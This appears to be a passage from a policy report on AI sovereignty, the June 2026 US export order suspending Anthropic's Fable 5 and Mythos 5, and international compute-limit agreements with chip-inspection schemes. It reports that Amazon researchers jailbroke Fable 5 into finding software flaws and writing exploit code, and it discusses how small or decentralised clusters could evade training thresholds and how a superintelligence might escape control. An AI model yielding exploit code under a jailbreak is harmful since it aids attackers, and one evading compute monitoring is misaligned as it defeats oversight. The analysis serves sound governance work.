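American firms were the only identified source of operator-linked investment in 26 countries, and Chinese firms were the only one in eight. Only five countries had both. Most governments that rely on a foreign operator would therefore have to bring in a new supplier before they could play American and Chinese cloud companies against each other.

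A legal claim does not guarantee control. If the host government and the operator's home government give conflicting orders, the outcome depends on which one can do the operator more harm and on any agreements between the two governments.

### Foreign partners in "sovereign" projects

Many governments have started their own AI projects to reduce this dependence. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index first published in April 2026 and updated in August, tracks 185 projects that have material public investment and an explicit link to national interests. About 59 per cent are for infrastructure, 32 per cent for models and 9 per cent for data.

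More than three-fifths of the tracked infrastructure and model projects have at least one disclosed foreign partner. Four-fifths of those projects, or about half of all tracked projects, involve a US company. Nvidia supplies chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects.

One of the largest such projects is Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion "sovereign AI cloud" for government and regulated industries. It is in the Emirates, so Abu Dhabi controls the territory, but it depends on two American companies, Oracle for the cloud service and Nvidia for the more than 4,000 Blackwell chips that do the computing.

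The August update found a shift towards independence. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner had risen from 31 to 37 per cent since April, and such projects made up about half of those added since January. Some of the rise may reflect missing information. The University of Cape Town, for example, has not disclosed what chips its planned African computing centre will use. CNAS finds it hard to imagine a sovereign compute project outside China that needs no American technology, so many of the 37 per cent probably use American chips.

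Models show a similar pattern. Of the 25 projects that adapt an open-weight model and name it, 14 use Meta's Llama. But 21 projects were training their own models from scratch in June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. One is SK Telecom's A.X K1, which the company trained on Nvidia chips it had bought. It published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change them.

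American companies also sell products meant to give customers more sovereignty. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) surveyed such products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. It found that they can give customers more control over computing and data, but often leave them dependent on the supplier in a different way.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who use it to defend software against attack.

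Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

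The order was an export control. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to have a licence to send the models abroad or share them with foreigners in the United States. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of export-control powers against a particular frontier model.

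Lutnick's letter did not detail the security concern. An official told Axios that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos (bypass its safeguards). The administration had already tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to delay the release. It wanted the model locked down until the government strengthened its own defences, which the official thought could take a few weeks.

Anthropic later identified the other company as Amazon in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic repeated the test with weaker models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same attack code.

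Anthropic had an interest in this result. If it is right, the reported technique gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. But the government may have worried less about those flaws than about what else a jailbroken model could do. Anthropic had warned in April that an earlier Mythos was too dangerous for public release. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, also raises the possibility that the limits were political retribution, since Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon.

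The White House next asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before release, a first for an American AI company, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to about 20 government-approved companies. OpenAI called this voluntary, Fortune (2026) reported, but objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default" (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). The White House later cleared a general release for 9 July, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

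Also on 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of attempts, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

As a condition of lifting the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

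### How allied governments responded

European politicians called the order a "kill switch". Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had lost a model they were testing. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes a reaction across French parties, from the centrist Gabriel Attal to the far-right leader Jordan Bardella. The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky urged the EU to pool compute with Canada, Britain and other middle powers.

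The order came three days before a G7 summit in Evian, France, where leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give chosen countries or companies access to advanced American models. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that wider access was in America's interest, because nobody would buy AI that could stop at any moment (Stargardter (2026), in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). The leaders also asked officials to study the effects of frontier AI on finance, productivity and jobs.

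The summit produced no guarantee of access. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) notes that leaders did not address how American and Chinese models are used in other countries. An agreement between Anthropic and the US government ended the controls two weeks later, and none of the reported conditions concerned allies.

The European Commission had proposed the EU's main legislative response before the order, on 3 June. The package includes the Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. According to Tech Policy Press, the act would set four levels of sovereignty for cloud services, with stricter rules on ownership and location for sensitive work. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts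 would have to meet a strong European standard. The EU had also been planning its AI gigafactories for more than a year. The order strengthened the case for these programmes but did not change much of their content.

Allies disagree about what the order meant. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* treats it as the moment the kill switch became real. The law professor Théodore Christakis replies that it may have been a legitimate or misguided response to a security problem, but was not a deliberate move against Europe (Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*). Christakis is probably right about the motive, since the order covered all foreigners and Americans lost access too. But American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, so allies still fared worse.

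### What each kind of independence would have protected

Suppose a French hospital had been testing Fable 5 on 12 June. France could have prepared in several ways, none of which would have kept Fable 5 running legally, though some would have kept a weaker model available:

| Preparation | Fable 5 | A weaker model | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in France, run by an American company | Lost | Available unless the operator also receives an order | Operator, chip maker, model developer |
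| Chips in France, owned by a French company | Lost | Available | Chip maker, and the developer of any closed model |
| A French lab such as Mistral | Lost | Available | Chip maker |
| A downloaded open-weight model | Lost | Available if the hospital has chips to run it | Chip maker, and the developer for new versions |

**Local chips** would not have helped with Fable 5, because the order applied to the model and its users wherever the data centre was. If a copy had been on Amazon's servers near Paris, the French government could in theory have ordered the staff to keep it running. But the engineers who could do that answer to American companies, and American labs would probably not send another model to France afterwards. Local chips would have helped more if the problem had been a shortage of computing capacity.

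If a data centre is locally owned, the US government has one fewer company to instruct, but in June it instructed the model's developer instead. A French cloud company with its own copy of Fable 5 would still have been affected. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the licence requirement, which also covered re-export and transfers within a foreign country. The French company could have ignored the rule, but it would have risked penalties and the loss of its supply of Nvidia chips.

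A locally owned lab offers more protection. No order to Anthropic could have affected Mistral's models. But Google owns DeepMind, and if the US government imposed the same order on Google's Gemini, it could bar British users and many of DeepMind's researchers in London from using the model they had built.

**Open-weight models** run on the hospital's own servers would have protected its access most reliably. Chinese open-weight models were then about as good as Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Kimi K2.7 was as good as Fable 5 for the flaws in Amazon's report. But a bank or power company that needed Mythos 5 to check its defences would have had no equivalent, since Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws.

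Open weights and local chips work best together. ChinaTalk estimated that serving all of China's AI users takes about 431,000 H100e of installed chips. France has about 69 million people and China about 1.4 billion, so at the same use per person France would need:

431,000 × 69 million ÷ 1.4 billion ≈ 21,000 H100e

Mistral's site near Paris alone has about 34,500 H100e. The estimate is rough, and AI agents could push demand much higher, but a basic national fallback seems affordable for a country of France's size.

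In June 2026 hardly anyone needed such a fallback, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and customers could return to Opus 4.8 at once. Nolan quotes Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, who doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of an all-out race. Her argument is strong for a hospital that can work with an older model, but weaker for cyber defence, where an attacker with the better model may find a flaw first.

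Leicht recommends that importers be able to switch between American suppliers, but this offered only partial protection. From 26 to 30 June, the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI were restricted. Users could still use older models from either company, but an order that also covered those would have left them with only Mistral, Chinese models and any models they had already downloaded.

In a longer cut-off, chip supply would also matter. An export ban does not disable chips a country already has, so a fallback could run for years on existing hardware. But the country could not easily add capacity or replace broken parts, and without new weights from abroad it would have to improve the model on its own.

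## How many countries an agreement on frontier AI would have to include

In June 2026 a single order from the US government cut off users worldwide from Anthropic's best models. Limiting how companies develop such models would take more than one government, but people disagree about how many. Some think the United States and China are enough, some want almost every country to join, and others want middle powers to start without those two. The answer depends largely on how small a training run the agreement has to cover.

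### The case for two, for all and for starting without the two

About four-fifths of the world's AI compute is in the United States and China, and their companies do nearly all frontier training. American companies also supply most of the chips in other countries, so the two governments could limit a newcomer's access to hardware without its consent. Two countries can also negotiate and amend a deal faster than 190 can. Both governments may want a deal, since GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) finds that the major powers are beginning to agree about catastrophic risks even as they compete over chips.

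Supporters of a universal agreement reply that a limit in two countries would drive the work to others. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue that India, Singapore, Brazil and other countries of the global South matter more than most research on AI governance assumes. Developers could train dangerous models on these countries' supercomputers or in foreign-owned data centres on their soil, and local developers could adapt powerful open-weight models. By 2023, India had built 18 supercomputers under one national programme, four of them among the world's 500 fastest. The paper opens with Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman's warning that one badly governed country or company could undermine the rules everywhere else.

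The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group, believes that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper by MIRI researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), estimates that if only the US paused, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

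Starting with middle powers makes sense if neither superpower will act. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to stop AI development. Middle powers include the EU, with a market of about 450 million people, and the Netherlands and South Korea, which hold chokepoints in the chip supply chain. They also have most of the seats in any international body. According to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), they increasingly see the need to cooperate, and Britain should help them do it. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that a crisis could lead to global coordination and recommend preparing for such a crisis. A text that middle powers had already agreed on would then save time.

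The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines is an encouraging but imperfect precedent. Canada and other mid-sized countries pushed it through without the United States, Russia or China, and most of the world joined. However, a country that gives up landmines makes its own fields safer whatever other countries do, while countries that do little frontier training would change very little by agreeing to limit it until the United States and China followed.

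### What governments and researchers have proposed

The MIRI draft calls for near-universal membership, with an executive council run by the United States and China that could later admit other powerful states. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions. Members would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of what was used to train DeepSeek-R1. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models. The halt could last decades, until researchers had a long record of solving the problem of keeping AI systems aligned with human goals.

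Scher and colleagues expect most countries to follow the two leaders, some in return for security or access to AI infrastructure and others under the threat of sanctions. They admit that the plan would mean giving up useful technology, ending the American lead and exposing some secrets to inspectors. They propose reaching the agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

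Talks between the United States and China have barely reached that first stage. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping launched a dialogue on AI at the White House on 24 September 2026 but left their technology competition unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The American version of the agreement refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, refers to AI. The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, though Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it's unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

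In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out plans to share testing methods through the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on AI safety but gives few details. None of the reported points limits training. The US also tightened its chip controls on China that week, so the two countries are still trying to outbuild each other. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

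In July 2025, China's government proposed its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. China has promoted it mainly as a way to share technology and coordinate rules, especially with developing countries. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, warn that competing regimes led by the G7 and China could split technical standards and disrupt AI supply chains. They also see a risk that new international bodies will lack substance.

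Britain made its own proposal on 30 November 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
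- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Burnham said the issue was urgent because AI may soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, will offer its expertise to other countries and publish proposed standards before the Miami summit.

The compact is a middle power's initiative, but it would include both superpowers because they belong to the G20. Krasodomski (2026) concludes in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs their support. Britain plans to seek international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026), so it will be asking other countries to accept safeguards that it has not yet written into its own law.

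| Text | Who takes part | Main requirements | Limit on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | The United States and China, then nearly all countries | Chip tracking, inspections, research restrictions | 10²⁴ operations |
| US–China dialogue | Two countries | Talks on risks, incident channel | None reported |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding members, without the United States | Cooperation and common rules | None proposed |
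| Manchester Compact | The G20, if its members agree | Human control, disclosure, independent checks | None proposed |
| EU AI Act | 27 countries, and any company that sells models there | Testing, security, incident reports | None, but extra duties above 10²⁵ |

### How inspectors would check

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Owners and governments can keep people from using chips because chips are physical objects. Officials can count chips and compare their speeds. Several steps in chipmaking can each be done by only a few companies, so governments can track new chips from the factory.

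The MIRI draft turns these properties into a procedure:

1. Chip makers and owners report what they produce and hold.
2. Intelligence and police agencies look for undeclared chips, using supply-chain records, power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.
3. Owners move every group of more than 16 H100e into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
4. Inspectors with physical access to the chips check whether they are serving existing models or training new ones.
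5. For approved training runs, inspectors also check that the developer uses only permitted methods.

An inspector can often tell from the traffic between chips whether they are training a model or serving users, because only a training run connects thousands of them. This is harder during reinforcement learning, when a model spends much of its time producing answers, just as it does when serving users. Sastry and colleagues discuss physically limiting the connections between chips, so that small groups could serve users but could not be combined for a large training run. They also discuss multiparty control, under which a risky run could start only with the consent of several parties.

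The limit of 16 H100e is well chosen for enforcing the ban. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 156 million seconds ≈ 5 years

But they would pass 10²² in 18 days, so people with small clusters could easily evade the approval rule. An owner could also try to link many small clusters over the internet. For this reason, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a later paper from the same MIRI team, names decentralised training as research that an agreement might have to prohibit.

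Finding the chips that already exist would be the hardest part. The 660,000 H100e that smugglers had probably brought into China by the end of 2025 would be enough for 27 clusters of 24,000 H100s, each able to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in four months. The Chinese government would have to declare chips that entered the country in breach of US law, and the US government would have to believe the declaration. Scher and colleagues reject relying on voluntary declarations alone because each side would assume the other was hiding something. They also reject tracking only new chips because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if those chips become a small share of the world's stock.

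Newer hardware will make chips easier to hide. Two of Nvidia's Rubin chips would be enough to reach the limit of 16 H100e, so inspectors would have to account for almost every chip.

### Which countries could exceed a limit

The number of countries an agreement would have to include depends on the threshold, because a smaller training run needs proportionally fewer chips. The table assumes a four-month run and rental prices of $1.30 to $2 per chip-hour.

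| Operations | H100s needed | Rental cost | Countries that probably have enough chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 24,000 | $90–140 million | About 12: the United States, China, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, India, Japan, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and the Emirates |
| 10²⁵ | 2,400 | $9–14 million | The same 12, plus Israel, Italy, Spain, Switzerland and probably Canada |
| 10²⁴ | 240 | $0.9–1.4 million | Most of the 33 countries where large cloud companies offer AI chips, and some others |

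The top row is the least certain. Mistral's site in France and Jupiter in Germany each meet the threshold of 24,000 H100e on one site, though Jupiter only narrowly. Malaysia and Japan qualify through clusters that Chinese companies have agreed to rent, and the United Arab Emirates through the first phase of Stargate UAE, due in 2026. Britain, Finland, India, Saudi Arabia and South Korea have enough chips in total, but may not have enough on one site. Other countries may be missing because nobody has published figures for them.

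American or Chinese companies own or rent many of the chips in Malaysia and the Gulf, so Washington and Beijing could stop most large runs there by giving orders to their own companies. That would not work for Jupiter, Mistral's site, or the clusters that South Korean and Indian organisations control. A US-Chinese limit at 10²⁶ would therefore need the cooperation of perhaps half a dozen other governments.

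An agreement between only the United States and China would not be enough at a threshold of 10²⁴ operations, because a training run of that size costs about $1 million and labs in many countries have the skill to do it. Besides American and Chinese labs, those that have trained models above that level include Mistral, Google DeepMind, two Emirati institutes, Japan's Preferred Networks and the Swiss universities behind Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The largest model from India's Sarvam came close, at 7 × 10²³ operations. South Korean and Canadian labs have probably trained models above 10²⁴ too.

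A high threshold would involve fewer countries but restrict very little. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a ban above that level would have allowed them. To halt progress at the frontier, an agreement has to set its threshold well below 10²⁶ and therefore cover many more countries.

### How falling costs erode a fixed threshold

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed falls threefold a year, while the more recent estimate by Ho and colleagues is sixfold. If progress continued at either rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would later take:

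| Year | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2028 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 2029 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 2030 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 7.7 × 10²² |

The time until such a model fits under a limit of 10²⁴ is:

log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years, or log 100 ÷ log 6 ≈ 2.6 years

A limit that covers the hardware in a dozen countries today would have to cover several dozen countries within about five years to prevent the same models from being built. This is the main weakness in the comparison between chips and uranium that Sastry and colleagues make in an appendix. The amount of enriched uranium in a bomb has not changed much in decades, so nuclear inspectors can keep looking for roughly the same quantity.

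The same arithmetic roughly supports MIRI's estimate of how long a halt by only the United States and China would last. South Korea's planned frontier project would have about a twentieth of the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. If the leaders stopped and algorithms kept improving, those improvements alone would close a twentyfold gap in 1.7 to 2.7 years. It might take longer, because American and Chinese labs do much of the research that reduces the compute needed for training.

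Because better algorithms would erode a compute threshold, MIRI proposes restricting algorithmic research as well. Scher and colleagues call this "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. They think monitoring home computers would be wrong even if it were possible, and inspectors would eventually have to do it if algorithms kept improving. Progress can also come in sudden jumps that average rates don't show. The transformer design alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, and another invention of that size could undermine a threshold with little warning.

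Under the draft, governments would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to watch the researchers who can advance the frontier, probably thousands or tens of thousands of people. This might work for now, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* predicts that AI systems will take over much of the research, leaving fewer people to interview. Inspectors would then have to examine what the chips were doing, which again requires finding every chip.

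Distillation creates another gap. DeepSeek used around 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into other models. For the version with 32 billion parameters, that comes to:

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ operations

This is less than a tenth of the level at which the draft would require approval, although the smaller model had already gone through a much larger first stage of training. A country that had downloaded strong open-weight models before the agreement could keep using them to improve weaker ones without approaching the banned level of compute. Sastry and colleagues add that narrow models with dangerous abilities may need little compute. Compute limits are therefore best suited to stopping larger general models, and they would need support from other rules even if every country joined.

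### The EU AI Act as influence without compute

Europe has roughly 3 to 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, but the EU AI Act applies to any company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and reduce them, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents.

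Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a model off the market and to fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue was running at $30 billion a year in the spring of 2026, which would make its maximum fine $900 million. That is about two weeks of the company's reported spending on compute, so losing European customers would probably hurt it more.

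OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models in 2025, though Meta refused. The EU can evidently use the size of its market to obtain testing and disclosure without having many chips, which supports the idea that middle powers can begin on their own.

But the power to close a market only matters for models that companies want to sell there. The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Anthropic already has stronger models than the ones it sells, and a lab worried about dangerous abilities or regulators could keep its best models internal for longer. A developer could also choose not to release a model in Europe. The EU therefore has much less influence over whether companies train models than over how they test and document the ones they sell.

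Further up the supply chain, the Netherlands and South Korea could in principle refuse to supply chipmakers that serve a lab outside the agreement. But such a ban would take effect slowly, and the United States could retaliate, since ASML's EUV machines depend on light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego. Middle powers could use the threat of a ban to get the superpowers to negotiate, but probably not to impose a halt on them.

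### Who would have agreed to the rules

A two-power deal would bind countries that had no part in writing it. Under the MIRI draft, members would start with export controls against states that stay outside. If one of those states went on to build superintelligence, members could move from sanctions to measures that "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. They could act against a data centre on that state's own soil for breaking a limit its government had never accepted.

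The terms would also favour countries that already have strong models. OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling models they had trained before the halt, while Mistral could not train another model the size of Mistral Large 3, which took about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. South Korea would have to abandon its frontier project. According to GCSP, India and many countries in the global South care most about who gets access to frontier models and on what conditions. A halt could leave them permanently dependent on other countries' models.

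Scher and colleagues have a serious answer to this objection. A superintelligence that escaped control would threaten everyone, including people whose governments had no say in building it, and today a handful of company executives decide whether to build it, with little public oversight. If the danger is as great as MIRI believes, two governments that stopped it would also protect the excluded countries. The argument is much weaker if the danger is modest, because those countries would give up growth and independence for little benefit.

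The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that unequal rules can win wide support. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of it, and it lets only five countries keep nuclear weapons. Almost every other country joined, partly in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the five would work towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out and built bombs. An AI agreement led by two powers might similarly attract most countries but miss a few of the most capable.

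Abungu and colleagues point out that countries in the global South have shaped earlier agreements through the arguments they adopted. In climate talks, many argued that moving quickly away from fossil fuels would slow their growth. In disputes over drug patents, they argued that public health should come before intellectual property. If they decide that highly capable AI is essential to their development, they could resist limits on it in the same way.

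An AI agreement could offer other countries subsidised access to existing models, a share of the monitored compute and seats on the council. Scher and colleagues allow for more council members but want few parties to have the power to change the rules, so that the agreement can adapt quickly. However, inspectors would need access to large clusters in about ten countries besides the United States and China, so a council of only those two would depend on the cooperation of governments it had excluded.
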